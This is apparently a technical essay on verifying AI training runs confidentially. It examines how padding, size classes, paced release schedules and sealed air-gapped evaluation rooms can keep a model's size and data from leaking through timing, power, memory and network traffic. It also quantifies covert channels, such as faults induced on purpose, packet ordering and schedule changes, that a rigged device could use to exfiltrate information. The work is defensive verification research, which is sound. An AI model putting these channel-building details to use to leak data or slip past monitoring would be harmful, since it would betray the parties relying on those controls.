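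Even a dense model breaks the second rule in one place. It turns each token into a vector by reading one row of a large table, so the address depends on the text. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025) studies virtual machines protected by AMD's TEE, where the host can follow memory accesses in blocks of 4 kilobytes. At a layer width of 8,192 and 16 bits per number, a row fills 16 kilobytes, or four blocks. If the prover kept the table in the server's main memory, the host could probably work out which tokens the program read. AMD, Intel and Arm all leave it to application developers to prevent leaks of this kind. Intel's remedy for such lookups is to read the whole table every time and keep only the entry needed.

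Mixture-of-experts models depart further from the rules. A small router network chooses the experts for each token, so the text determines how many tokens each expert receives and how large its matrices are. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes training software that originally copied these counts to the central processor, where the host's software handled them. The new version keeps the counts on the graphics chips, which improves speed and should also hide them from the host, but it still multiplies matrices of uneven size.

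A constant-time version would pad every expert's share to the same size. If the busiest expert received more tokens than that, the program would have to drop some, and a rerun that dropped tokens the original run had kept would not reproduce its weights. Preventing this requires giving each expert room for every token. Tao and colleagues give the example of a layer with 128 experts where each token uses 4. This padding would multiply the experts' work by 32. A developer might decide against it, because uneven routing mostly reveals something about the text. The total number of token-expert pairs stays the same however the router distributes them.

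Text of varying length causes less trouble. Handling each document at its own length would take longer for longer documents, but training programs commonly pack or pad text into sequences of equal length. Olmo-core runs every position through the model, even if it is padding or doesn't count towards the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Tao and colleagues treat this as wasted work, but it is useful to a prover who wants to hide the amount of real data, because a padding token takes as much computation as a real one.

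Filtering can reveal how much of the data was unsuitable, since a program that discards documents has fewer left to process. The program can avoid this by keeping those documents in the batch and ignoring their contribution to the loss. If a data check stops at the first forbidden document, its running time similarly reveals how far into the data set that document was. Intel describes the same flaw in password comparisons that stop at the first wrong letter, which lets an attacker find the password letter by letter. The corrected program compares every letter, collects the differences in one variable and gives its answer at the end. A re-execution job can likewise finish all its steps and compare all the weights, even if it finds a mismatch early.

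Some developers also stop training when the loss falls below a threshold, so the number of steps depends on the values. Re-executing a recorded stretch of training avoids this if the parties fix the number of steps beforehand. A job that trained a new model would have to run the maximum number of steps and discard any steps after the loss crossed the threshold.

Power is harder to deal with, because it can differ even when the operations and shapes are identical. Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with different numbers in the matrices and found that power varied by up to 67 percent. Kimpson and colleagues give the standard formula for the power a chip spends on switching its circuits:

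P = αCV²f

Here C is the total capacitance of the circuits, V the voltage, f the clock frequency and α the fraction of the capacitance that switches in each cycle. The numbers being multiplied change α, even when the code follows all three rules.

Power differences can also cause timing differences, because a chip lowers its clock frequency when it reaches its power limit. Intel covers this effect in separate guidance, and Tao and colleagues list value-dependent multiplication times among the overheads of running mixture-of-experts models. In *Telekine*, Hunt, Jia and colleagues (2020) found that the time a network spent on each layer depended on the image it was processing, at least on AMD chips, probably because multiplying by zero took a different amount of time. The total running time revealed very little about the image. For a job lasting hours, differences between values should matter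 far less than differences in size.

### Padding to a fixed budget

To hide the shapes as well, the parties can agree on a fixed level of resource use and pad every job to match it.

1. The parties agree on the hardware, the verification program and three caps: the largest number of parameters, tokens per step and steps that a job may have. They calculate the footprint of a job that reaches all three caps. The deadline has to allow for the least efficient training code they will accept, since the prover's code is secret.
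2. The prover pads the checkpoint and the training data to the sizes that the caps imply, encrypts them and sends them to the evaluation environment.
3. The program reserves as much memory as the largest permitted job would need and fills whatever the real job leaves empty.
4. The program runs the maximum number of steps, all of equal length. Real training takes up part of each step and dummy multiplications take up the rest. When the real steps run out, the program continues with steps that consist only of dummy work.
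5. The program holds the result until the deadline and then sends a message of fixed length.

The earlier example ran 100 steps of a 70-billion-parameter model on 64 H100s, with 4 million tokens per step. If the caps are 140 billion parameters, 8 million tokens per step and 100 steps, every checkpoint transfer is 1.68 TB and every data transfer is 3.2 GB. The model and optimizer state appear to occupy 2.24 TB, and the job lasts 7.4 hours. An observer who applied the formulas for memory, traffic and time would always get the caps.

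The padding has to go inside each step. If the program finished the real steps first and did the dummy work afterwards, the power would drop every 66 seconds for 1.8 hours and then change rhythm. The interval would reveal the product of parameters and tokens per step, and the change would reveal when the real job ended. With padding inside the steps, every step takes 265 seconds, whatever the model.

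The dummy multiplications also need realistic numbers. Matrices full of zeros would take the same time but cause less switching, so they would draw less power. The dummy work doesn't have to be training, though. Kimpson and colleagues showed that one power trace can fit many workloads, so the prover could choose dummy work whose power draw is easy to adjust to a target level.

### Where a fixed budget fails

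When a model is too large for the cap, the program can run a full dummy job and report at the deadline that it couldn't carry out the check, but the verifier can infer from that report that the model is over the cap. Splitting the job in two doesn't help if the verifier can count the jobs. An agreement that prohibits models above a certain size avoids this problem, because the parties can set the cap at that limit and the verifier is entitled to know about any model that exceeds it. Without such a limit, the parties have to guess how large models will become during the life of the agreement.

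Crashes are a second problem, because a program that restarts after a hardware fault may miss the deadline, and the delay may reveal how much work it repeated. The parties can reserve time for repairs and use it in every job, whether or not a fault occurs. If the program saves its state every 10 steps, for example, it repeats at most 10 steps after a fault. Reserving time for 120 steps instead of 100 would then cover the repeated work from two faults, but not the time to restart.

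Faults can reveal a job's size even when the program meets every deadline it can. A job near the memory cap is more likely to run out of memory than a small one, and a large job spends more of its time on real work. If the program reported only faults in real work, larger jobs would fail more often, and over hundreds of checks the failure rate would reveal job size. The program therefore has to treat a fault in dummy work the same way as a fault in real work.

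The hardest requirement is that nobody can tell dummy work from real work. Kocher warned that when a program uses a timer to delay its answer, a change in power consumption may still show when the calculation finished, so step 5 of the procedure does not work without step 4. Even with step 4, a fast meter might detect when dummy multiplications replace real ones in each training step, because real training pauses for communication at times that depend on the model.

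The program could avoid that transition by padding every model to the largest permitted shape with rows, columns and layers that don't affect the result, so that the chips always perform the same operations. But larger matrices can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which affects rounding. The rerun might then differ slightly from the recorded weights, and the verifier would have to accept a wider tolerance. Separate dummy work doesn't change the recorded arithmetic, but it is easier to detect.

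Encrypted memory can also reveal which parts of a job are padding. On the AMD machines that Zhang and colleagues tested, writing the same value to the same address always produces the same encrypted value, and the host can read the encrypted memory. They found that this exposed information even in a constant-time program designed to hide which data it was using. A host watching a padded training job in such memory could see the real weights change after every step while the padding stayed the same, unless the program rewrote the padding too. AMD plans to close this leak on its newer Zen 5 processors by hiding the encrypted values from the host.

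Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can also remove the protection without anyone noticing. Pornin describes a function that copies one array over another only if a secret condition holds, written to do the same work in either case. The trick worked in about 2015, but a recent version of the Clang compiler turned it back into a branch that skips the copying when the condition is false. Compilers also routinely delete calculations whose results the program never uses, which includes most dummy work. The parties would therefore need to inspect the compiled program and measure it on the actual hardware.

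### Identical small units

The parties could cut all checks into identical small units and run the same number every day, instead of padding each check to the size of the largest. A larger model would need more units. When the prover ran out of real units, the environment would run dummy ones.

Hunt and colleagues' system, Telekine, does this on a much smaller scale. It protects programs that send their calculations to a graphics chip in someone else's data centre. The host can't read the encrypted commands but can normally see when they arrive and how large they are. Telekine sends them on a fixed schedule. For instance, it might send 16 commands every 3 milliseconds, each starting a calculation, and transfer 4 megabytes of data in each direction every 6 milliseconds. It pads short commands, splits large transfers and fills empty slots with commands that do nothing.

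The method worked for training image-recognition networks, but it leaves three gaps for a training check. Hunt and colleagues used one schedule for neural networks and another for graph algorithms, so an observer could tell which kind of job was running. They also let the user decide whether to disguise the total running time, which is one of the most revealing measurements in a training check. And they excluded power, heat and sound. A command that does nothing looks like any other encrypted command to the host, but it uses so little power that a meter on the cable could detect it.

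For training checks, a unit could be a ten-minute slot on the 64-chip cluster. At 40 percent utilisation, the cluster performs about 1.5 × 10^19 operations per slot, so each stretch in the example needs 12 slots, the last of them almost all dummy work. All 375 stretches need 4,500 slots. If every prover received 144 slots a day for 90 days, or 12,960 in total, the remaining 8,460 would be dummies. A model with twice as many parameters would need 8,625 slots and leave 4,335 dummies. The environment would have to release all verdicts on the last day, because the date each check finished would otherwise reveal its size.

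This arrangement handles failures better than a single large budget does. A fault spoils ten minutes of work, and the rerun replaces a dummy slot. An unusually large check can use slots that smaller checks leave free, as long as the total stays under the cap. However, the program has to keep its state between slots, and if it stores that state elsewhere, it must pad those transfers too.

Jobs in slots of equal length can still be told apart by their activity within the slot. In a ten-minute slot, the 70-billion-parameter model completes about nine training steps, while a 7-billion-parameter model with the same batch size completes about 90, and a power meter would show the difference immediately. The slots therefore have to contain the same operations, for example a fixed number of multiplications of equally large blocks, with communication at fixed times. This approach is plausible because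 chips already divide large matrices into blocks, but it raises the same rounding problem as enlarging the matrices.

### Hardware with a fixed schedule

Ordinary processors make this harder because they decide many things while a program is running, such as what to keep in the cache. Vaswani, Volos and colleagues (2023), in *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*, describe a chip that decides much less while a program runs. Their design, ITX, adds a TEE to an AI chip made by Graphcore. The chip has 1,472 cores, each with its own small memory, for a total of about 900 megabytes.

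Before the job starts, a compiler divides every layer of the model among the cores and decides when each core will calculate and when it will exchange data. Reading from a core's memory always takes the same time, so the chip needs no cache and doesn't predict which instructions will come next. The cores all calculate, wait for one another, exchange data and repeat. A job has the whole chip to itself until it ends, which keeps other tenants from measuring delays on shared parts. Encryption engines at the edge of the chip decrypt incoming data and encrypt outgoing data.

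Together these features hide the data, the weights and the pattern of memory accesses on the chip. Traffic with the host happens at fixed intervals, so the host can time a whole batch but not individual layers. The compiler can also check in advance whether memory accesses depend on the data and add padding where they do.

ITX still lets the host observe the size and number of batches, and an attacker can measure the chip's power and the length of each round of calculation and exchange. Vaswani and colleagues accept this because, they argue, such measurements reveal little about typical machine-learning jobs. That is reasonable if the secret is, for example, the content of medical records, but in a confidential training check, the size and number of batches are among the main things the prover wants to hide. A fixed schedule makes a job's duration predictable, which helps the parties set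 a tight deadline, but without padding it also gives an observer a cleaner measurement.

In ITX, when several parties who don't trust one another train a model together, each reviews the training script and compiles it to confirm that the result matches the program on the chip. A verifier who did this would learn the model's architecture. To avoid this, the parties could compile one program for the largest permitted shapes and supply the real dimensions as encrypted data. This would in effect build the fixed budget into the schedule.

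Restarts could also let the verifier work out how far a job had progressed, unless the program saved checkpoints at times that didn't depend on the model. When a job resumes from a checkpoint, the attestation report includes how many times it has resumed and which checkpoint it is starting from.

Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a single chip, with image-recognition networks of up to 110 layers, and had not yet implemented secure resumption. The weights, gradients and optimizer state of a 70-billion-parameter model would fill the memory of more than 1,200 such chips. The prototype doesn't encrypt the links between chips, so anyone who could tap those links could read the data from a job of that size. The design allows for encrypted links in later versions, but encryption alone would leave the volume and timing of the traffic visible.

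## The view that a size class may be disclosed and the rest counted

A single fixed budget hides a job's size completely, but it requires padding the smallest check to the size of the largest. A less demanding policy lets observers learn a job's approximate size. The parties agree on several footprints, called size classes, and the prover pads each job to the smallest class that holds it. They then count, in bits, what an observer could still learn. This policy comes from defences against timing attacks, where researchers call it bucketing, but nobody appears to have worked it out for confidential training checks.

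### What a compute threshold already gives away

The best argument for size classes is that an agreement on AI would probably require developers to declare something about scale anyway. A rule for runs above 10^25 operations, for example, only works if the regulator knows which runs exceed that threshold. Cankaya mentions total training computation among the high-level properties a verifier could check, but argues that it is too coarse to expose covert development on its own. Padding every job to hide a number the prover has already declared would waste computation.

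How much a declaration reveals depends on its form. If the prover declares only that a run stayed below the threshold, observers learn one bit. Declaring a size class would probably reveal more. If the prover declares the total number of operations, observers learn the product 6ND, but not the number of parameters (N) or the number of tokens (D). Many different models would fit the total of 6.3 × 10^24 operations in the earlier example.

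| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 35 billion | 30 trillion | 857 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| 230 billion | 4.6 trillion | 20 |
| 400 billion | 2.6 trillion | 7 |

A developer may have good reasons to keep the split between model size and training data secret. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run afterwards, so outsiders who know the ratio could partly infer the developer's plans for the model and the amount of data the developer has. Developers also choose different ratios. DeepMind used about 20 tokens per parameter for Chinchilla, and Meta used about 39 for the largest Llama 3.1.

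A declared total therefore justifies revealing the running time, but not memory use or the size of checkpoint transfers, because either could reveal N and therefore the split. If the verifier reruns an agreed 1 percent of the operations, the total checking time gives observers almost no new information. The natural classes here are bands of total operations, with the same memory use and transfer size for every model in a band. A band that covered all four models in the table would need 4.8 TB for every checkpoint, enough for 400 billion parameters. Every job in the band would also need the same step timing, because drops in power reveal how long each training step takes.

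### Counting what a class reveals

If the agreement doesn't require a declared total, the classes can refer to model size directly. Suppose models range from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and an observer can measure size to within 5 percent either way. The observer can tell two sizes apart if their error ranges don't overlap, which means that the larger must be at least 1.05/0.95, or about 1.105, times the smaller. The number of sizes the observer can separate is

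ln 1000 / ln 1.105 ≈ 69

The base-2 logarithm of 69 is 6.1, so one unpadded job leaks up to 6.1 bits. Classes reduce this number.

| Policy | Outcomes an observer can separate | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No padding, measurements within 5 percent | 69 | 6.1 bits |
| Each class twice the size of the last | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Each class four times the size of the last | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Each class ten times the size of the last | 3 | 1.6 bits |
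| One class for all jobs | 1 | 0 bits |

With doubling classes, the upper limits are 2 billion parameters, 4 billion, 8 billion and so on up to 1,024 billion. The prover pads a 70-billion-parameter model to 128 billion, so observers learn only that the original has between 64 and 128 billion parameters. Wider classes reveal less about a model's size but need more padding.

The number of possible outcomes also limits how much an observation can improve a guess. *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks* (Köpf and Smith, 2010) derives such limits for the chance that an attacker guesses a secret key in one attempt. If 69 sizes are equally likely, an observer has a one in 69 chance of guessing correctly without the observation. Seeing one of ten classes can raise that chance at most tenfold, to about one in seven.

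The figure of 3.3 bits applies if each class fixes all the measurements together. If the parties instead set up ten classes each for parameters, tokens per step and number of steps, observers could see 1,000 combinations, or 10 bits.

The bit count can also understate the harm to a particular developer. If press reports suggest that a model has either 60 or 70 billion parameters, and two size classes meet at 64 billion, disclosing the model's class shows which figure is correct. Parties who adopt size classes would need to consider who is likely to be in each class as well as how many classes there are.

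### Repeated jobs, growing models and chosen questions

The earlier audit consisted of 375 reruns of the same model. If every rerun falls in the same class, only ten histories are possible, so the whole audit leaks 3.3 bits. Counting 3.3 bits for each rerun would give 1,246 bits, which is wrong because the later reruns only repeat what the first revealed.

The total information disclosed rises when jobs change class. Suppose a verifier audits a developer 12 times over several years and the developer's models never get smaller. With ten classes, the number of possible class sequences over n audits is the number of ways to choose 9 items from n + 9. For 12 audits that is 293,930 sequences, or 18.2 bits.

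Much of this information comes from the dates of class changes. If a developer moves up a class in March, its model probably passed 64 billion parameters around then, so for a short time observers know the size quite precisely. If the developer moves up again in September, they can infer that the model doubled in size in six months. To prevent this, the prover could choose one class for the whole term of the agreement, with room for growth, or change class only on dates fixed in advance. Developers also often increase the batch size or sequence length during a single training run, so the class should fit the most demanding part of the run.

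A verifier who can choose the length of each stretch can learn much more. Suppose the classes have limits of 1, 2 and 4 × 10^20 operations. A rerun of 100 steps from the earlier example takes 1.68 × 10^20 operations and falls in the class up to 2 × 10^20, which shows that each step takes between 1 and 2 × 10^18. The verifier then asks for 141 steps, and the job moves up a class. At 118 steps it stays in the original class, and at 129 it moves up again. The verifier now knows that each step takes between 1.55 and 1.70 × 10^18 operations, which is about as precise as a direct measurement accurate to 5 percent.

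Size classes therefore work as intended only if the parties fix the length of the stretches beforehand, or if the prover picks the class based on the longest stretch the verifier may request.

### Why random padding wears off

Random padding has some appeal because it needs no class limits and could require less dummy work on average. But as the earlier example of one-hour delays showed, an observer can average the noise away over an audit. If the noise is independent from one job to the next and has a standard deviation of σ, the error in the average of n jobs is

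σ / √n

Each time the number of jobs quadruples, the error halves and the observer can distinguish twice as many sizes, a gain of one bit. More jobs don't weaken the protection from fixed classes, because averaging 375 identical measurements gives the same measurement.

The prover could instead draw one random factor for each model, say between 1 and 2, and scale every job by it. That noise would not average out during an audit. But if the prover kept the same factor as the model grew, observers could see the growth rate exactly. If it drew a new factor for every checkpoint, they could start averaging out the noise again.

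Wu and Ford (2015), in *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland*, note that early proposals for random noise came with no formal limit on leakage. The protection can also depend heavily on the program. Wei, Harris and colleagues, in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, tried to identify a program's secret input from its total running time. Their simulated attacker recorded 25 running times for each candidate input, then compared them with eight new ones. For a program that analyses networks of people or websites, the right input was among the attacker's top three guesses in 56.5 percent of cases, and random delays cut this to 17 percent. With the same delays in a web browser, the attacker still succeeded 41.5 percent of the time.

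In training checks, a prover who chooses the amount of noise by testing one model cannot assume that the same amount would protect a very different model. With size classes, the parties can count the possible outcomes in advance without knowing how running times vary.

### Schedules that slow down after a missed deadline

To assign a class, the prover has to know roughly how long a job will take. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a method for programs whose running time is hard to predict. A device or program called a mitigator sits between the source of the results and the outside world, and delays the results so that their timing reveals only a limited amount of information.

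The mitigator releases results on a schedule that it sets using only public information. It holds any result that is ready early until the next release time. If no result is ready by then, it switches to a slower schedule, usually by doubling the interval. Observers can predict every release under the current schedule, so they learn something only when a deadline passes without a result.

Suppose the schedule starts with one verdict every 30 minutes and the verifier requests the 375 reruns. The first rerun takes 1.8 hours, so it misses the deadlines at 30 minutes and one hour. The interval becomes two hours, and every later rerun fits. Observers conclude that each job takes between one and two hours. The mitigator has in effect reached the right doubling class by trial and error.

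Counting the possible schedules gives the limit on leakage. Suppose there are ten possible intervals, each twice as long as the last, and the schedule can only slow down. Then 375 jobs have as many possible histories as there are ways to choose 9 items from 384, so the schedule leaks at most 59 bits. If each job could independently use any of the ten intervals, the limit would be 1,246 bits.

When a system runs indefinitely, its schedule can double only about log₂ T times in an elapsed time T, measured in units of the first interval. Each doubling can happen at no more than T moments, so the total leakage is at most about (log₂ T)² bits. By contrast, a system that could either answer or stay silent in each unit of time could leak T bits.

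In *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, Zhang, Askarov and Myers extended the method to systems that respond to outside requests. They reported a leakage limit of 850 bits for 100,000 requests, with about 30 percent more delay. That is less than a hundredth of a bit per request, but 850 bits would be far too many if a hostile program could choose what information they carried.

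The guarantee holds only if the schedule doesn't depend on secrets and observers see only the released results. As Wu and Ford note, predictive mitigation doesn't stop an attacker who shares the machine and measures delays on its hardware. It also wouldn't stop someone with a power meter from seeing when a training check actually finished. The method therefore suits a verifier who waits outside for verdicts, but the operator of a shared site could still measure the timing it is meant to hide.

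Wei and colleagues found another weakness when they tested predictive mitigation in the Chrome browser against an attacker trying to identify which of 200 websites a user was loading. The defence reduced how often the right site was among the attacker's top three guesses from 69.8 percent to 10.7 percent. But the attacker still identified close to 9 percent of the sites with over 90 percent accuracy, and some of these were easier to identify than they had been without the defence. The exposed sites had running times near a point where the schedule doubled, so they sometimes finished just before the deadline and sometimes just after it. Few other sites produced the same mixture.

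Suppose the mitigator started each training check on the shortest schedule, and a rerun took within a minute of two hours. Some verdicts would appear after two hours and others after four. An observer who saw both would know that the true duration was very close to two hours, and could narrow it down further from the share of late verdicts. Fixed classes avoid this problem if the prover calculates the class from the job's dimensions before it starts and leaves a margin for slow runs. The prover can do this for re-execution because it knows the workload in advance, so an adaptive schedule is less useful here than for web browsing.

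### Pacing by a hypervisor

Wu and Ford later built Deterland, a hypervisor that applies similar ideas to whole virtual machines. A hypervisor is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them separate. Earlier methods often required programmers to rewrite their code, but Deterland can run ordinary Linux programs unchanged.

Deterland gives each virtual machine an artificial clock that advances with the number of instructions executed, so programs inside can't time one another precisely. It collects the machine's output during an interval and releases it as a bundle at the start of a later one. If the machine hasn't finished its share of instructions in time, no bundle is ready, and an outside observer learns at most one bit. Deterland then keeps the interval the same and adjusts the artificial clock to catch up, whereas predictive mitigation would slow the schedule.

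Wu and Ford found that an interval of about a millisecond worked best for ordinary software. At one bit per interval, leakage is at most 1 kilobit per second. They estimated the actual leakage at around 100 bits per second, much of it probably harmless. Leakage is highest when the machine has an even chance of meeting each deadline. If the artificial clock runs slowly enough, the machine always finishes its share of the work in time and leaks no timing information this way, but the processor sits idle for much of each interval.

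Deterland could not run the re-execution job in the example, because it supports only one virtual processor per machine and simulates all other hardware, so programs have no direct access to graphics chips. The limit on leakage would also depend on the interval. With an interval of one millisecond, a 1.8-hour job could leak up to 6.6 million bits, so the limit would not protect a model size that fits in seven bits. With an interval of one hour, the 375 reruns could leak up to about 690 bits over their 690 hours. A long job would still take more intervals than a short one, so the prover would have to combine pacing with a size class.

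### How many bits matter

Whether 3.3 bits is acceptable depends on what an agreement can tolerate. Cankaya treats hidden communication of up to kilobits per second as tolerable at the prover's ordinary servers, but warns that even single-digit bits can matter in the evaluation environment.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), 2026) gives the reasoning behind the higher figure. At the ordinary servers, the concern is that the prover might smuggle data past the verifier's network taps to run undeclared work, which usually needs a lot of data. At 5 kilobits per second, moving the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years, even at 8 bits per weight. Ordinary training spread across several sites would also be impractical, because the sites have to exchange gradients after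 every step. The channel could still carry about 20 gigabytes a year, but it is too slow to be worth the risk of getting caught.

In the evaluation environment, the verifier is the suspected cheat. Its programmable devices work directly on the prover's weights and training data, so a dishonest device could compute the answer to a question about them and send out only that answer. One bit is enough to report whether the training data includes a particular source. Seven bits can distinguish 128 values, more than enough to report a model's size to within 5 percent. The two tolerances are compatible because one limits how fast a prover can move bulk data, while the other limits how many facts a verifier can extract in total.

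Cankaya suggests that the parties agree on how many faults to allow before they investigate, and counts one bit of leakage per fault. But a device that chooses which check fails can send more than that. With 375 checks and at most one fault, the verifier could see 376 patterns, or 8.6 bits. Allowing up to three faults would raise this to about 8.8 million patterns, or 23 bits. If the environment reported only the total number of failures after the last check, three permitted faults would carry 2 bits, but the verifier wouldn't know which records to examine. Cankaya leaves open what leakage from faults and retries, if any, would be acceptable.

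The same distinction applies to size classes. A prover who accepts a leak of 3.3 bits about the size of its model knows what those bits will reveal. But a hostile device that could influence the class could use the same 3.3 bits to leak anything in the prover's data, by slowing selected jobs to push them into higher classes. Over 375 jobs, it could leak up to 1,246 bits. An adaptive schedule would limit the leak to 59 bits, still far above what Cankaya considers safe.

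The prover therefore has to commit to a class before the job enters the evaluation environment, and the environment has to release every verdict at the deadline for that class. If a job overruns, the environment should report a fault and count it against the agreed allowance, because moving the job to a larger class would increase the number of outcomes the device can select.

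## The view that observers should be kept from measuring the job

If nobody outside the room can measure the job, it can run at its natural size, with no need for a fixed budget, dummy work or an agreed list of size classes. A verification job may need only a few racks, and sealing a few guarded racks is easier than disguising a workload. Cankaya's evaluation environment comes closest to this approach, although its main purpose is to contain dishonest devices.

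A sealed room avoids several problems that padding creates. It works for any program, so nobody has to make dummy multiplications look like real ones. The rerun keeps its original arithmetic, so padding can't introduce rounding differences. A machine that finishes early can sit idle, because no outsider can see it. If the room is in the prover's own data centre, the prover also controls the walls, cables and guards that protect its secrets.

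### How the evaluation environment works

Cankaya assumes that neither rival state will ever trust a chip supplied by the other. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. The environment therefore contains at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They use different hardware, software and supply chains, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them. An air gap surrounds the clusters, and their only connections to the outside are a few controlled optical fibres.

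A check proceeds as follows.

1. The verifier sends in the hashes of the records it wants to examine. The fibre works in one direction only, because the sending end has a laser but no detector and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. The prover watches the fibre to confirm that no light travels back.
2. The prover supplies the matching records. Passive splitters, which are fused glass fibres without any electronics, deliver the same inputs to all three clusters.
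3. Each cluster checks the records against the hashes, re-executes the computation and applies the agreed rules.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree.
5. The prover's equipment converts the verdict from light into an electrical signal and back into light. It sends the new signal in a batch or at a random time. Any message hidden in the colour, polarisation or timing of the original light disappears.
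6. Splitters give both parties a copy. Another copy returns to the verifier's cluster, which can check that the prover's equipment hasn't changed the verdict.

If the cluster in step 6 detects a change, it needs a way to raise an alarm, but the alarm is itself a signal that leaves the room. Cankaya raises the same difficulty for network taps, where a secure alarm channel is still an open problem.

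The fast AI chips in each cluster don't have to be trustworthy. A much simpler device gives them the inputs but withholds the output the prover claimed, so a compromised chip can't copy it. The device then compares the chips' output with the claimed one.

Arms-control researchers have built similar systems for inspecting nuclear warheads. CIVET, which Cankaya cites, analyses radiation measurements on simple, inspectable hardware and shows inspectors only "go" or "no go". An AI check needs far more complex hardware and software, so Cankaya relies on comparing several clusters rather than requiring both sides to trust one.

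### Where each measurement could leave the room

The verifier's cluster inside the room can measure everything about the job, so the seal has to stop it from reporting what it finds. People and instruments outside can detect only what crosses the wall, and runtime, memory, power and network use each cross it differently.

The timing of the verdict can reveal how long the job ran. If the result were released as soon as it was ready, the verifier could subtract the time it sent the challenge from the time it received the verdict.

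An observer can measure the room's power use at the supply line. They can also estimate it from the temperature and flow of the cooling water, because almost all the electricity that enters the room leaves as heat. The water responds slowly, so these measurements would blur individual training steps, but they would still show when a 1.8-hour job started and stopped.

Traffic between the machines stays inside the room, but the transfer of records to the room can reveal communication volume. In the prover's own data centre, an 840 GB checkpoint travels only over the prover's cables. If the room is at a shared site, the checkpoint has to cross someone else's network or arrive on storage devices, and encryption doesn't hide its size. The prover can pad the transfer to a standard size without changing the computation.

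Outside observers have no comparable way to measure memory use, because a full memory chip and a half-empty one look much the same to them, apart from a small difference in power. They could learn the figure only if a device inside signaled it or someone carried the device away. The verifier therefore can't simply take its machines home after an audit. The parties would have to wipe them reliably or destroy them.

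### Releasing verdicts on a timetable

Sending results in batches hides how long each job took, but the number of results in a batch can still reveal the average. If the environment releases all finished verdicts at midnight, the 1.8-hour reruns from the earlier example would yield about 13 verdicts each night. Reruns of a model with twice as many parameters would yield six or seven. After a week, the verifier could estimate the running time fairly accurately.

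The environment can prevent this by releasing a fixed number of verdicts each night. At five a night, the 375 reruns would take 75 nights, and the timetable would look the same for any job shorter than 4.8 hours. A small stock of finished verdicts would cover an occasional slow job. This arrangement limits job size, as a fixed budget does, but the machines don't have to do dummy work in the spare time. The verifier might learn of a violation weeks late, which would be a serious drawback if the agreement were meant to stop a dangerous training run in progress.

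Cankaya also mentions random release times. An observer can average out random delays, as the earlier arithmetic shows, and Wu and Ford note that researchers have built covert timing channels that survive added noise. However, *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) gives conditions under which random delays offer a formal guarantee. One delay before the final output can protect a whole chain of programs if similar inputs lead to similar running times at each stage.

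This condition works best for secrets that change the measurements only slightly. In a job that reads 400 million tokens in 1.8 hours, one more document of 4,096 tokens adds about 0.07 seconds, so random delays of around a second could largely conceal whether the job included it. Model size is much harder to hide this way. The same job would take about 11 minutes with a 7-billion-parameter model and 111 minutes with a 70-billion-parameter one, and random delays would have to vary by many hours to hide that difference. A fixed timetable hides it completely for every job that fits within the allotted time.

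### Re-timing network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues provide the most detailed figures on re-timing. Their gateway mainly guards against the opposite leak, in which the prover smuggles the results of undeclared work past the verifier's monitors. It also has a stage, controlled by the prover, that re-times the hashes sent to the verifier. The same methods could stop a device in the evaluation environment from signalling to the verifier, but applying the figures to that case is an extrapolation.

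The gateway holds all packets for a short window, for example 10 milliseconds, and then sends them on a fixed schedule. This removes any message in the gaps between packets, but a sender can still vary how many packets it puts in each window. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second has room for about 625,000 packets of 200 bytes in 10 milliseconds, so the count can carry up to

log₂ 625,000 ≈ 19 bits

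per window, or about 1,900 bits per second. A sender who controls many connections can say much more through the order of the packets. If 1,000 connections each send one packet, the packets can arrive in 1,000! different orders, which is enough for about 8,500 bits.

Cankaya and colleagues reduce both channels by fixing the number of packets per connection in each window and the order in which connections take turns. The sender can then signal mainly by opening and closing connections. Some packet fields must contain random numbers for security, and a sender could also hide a message in those. Each party therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

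An evaluation environment could go further because it has so little to send. It could keep one connection open permanently and send five verdicts of equal length every night. The number, order and timing of the messages would then carry no information, though the content of the verdicts still could.

*IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) uses hardware to regularise traffic on a larger scale. A network card, effectively a separate computer, sits between each server and the network. It sends encrypted packets of fixed size at fixed intervals, whatever the server does, and fills gaps with dummy data. Fine-tuning Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters took only 2.1 to 4.1 percent longer, partly because the machines in a training cluster already exchange data in regular patterns. This could protect a job spread over several machines at a shared site. But Lee and colleagues assume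 that the data centre's hardware and physical security can be trusted, so the system does not protect against a meter on the power cable.

### Deliberate faults

Because all clusters must agree, a device with hidden code can signal to the verifier. Suppose hidden code in the verifier's cluster searches the training data for a particular book and gives a wrong verdict if the book is there. The clusters then disagree, no verdict comes out, and the verifier infers that the data contains the book. Each such fault leaks one bit, or more if the device can control which check fails.

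Releasing the majority verdict would stop the verifier from blocking a result. However, the prover and the third party could then outvote the verifier, which would have to accept verdicts that contradict its own machines' results.

Releasing verdicts on a timetable at least keeps the moment of failure from carrying information, because each verdict either appears on schedule or doesn't. By contrast, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a data centre which streams AI responses can encode about 13 bits in one faked failure by choosing which of 8,000 tokens to stop after. At 96 failures a day, which is plausible for 200,000 chips, that adds up to about a kilobit a day.

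Hardware sometimes fails, so the parties can't treat every missing verdict as an attack, and the quota of permitted faults has to cover genuine failures. The 96 failures a day come from Meta's experience training Llama 3, which works out at one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours. If each of the three clusters has 64 chips, the 375 reruns take about 133,000 chip-hours, so an audit with no cheating would have two or three failures. A quota of seven would keep the chance of a false alarm below 1 percent. But if a device were rigged to leak data and used all seven faults, the pattern of failed checks could carry about 47 bits.

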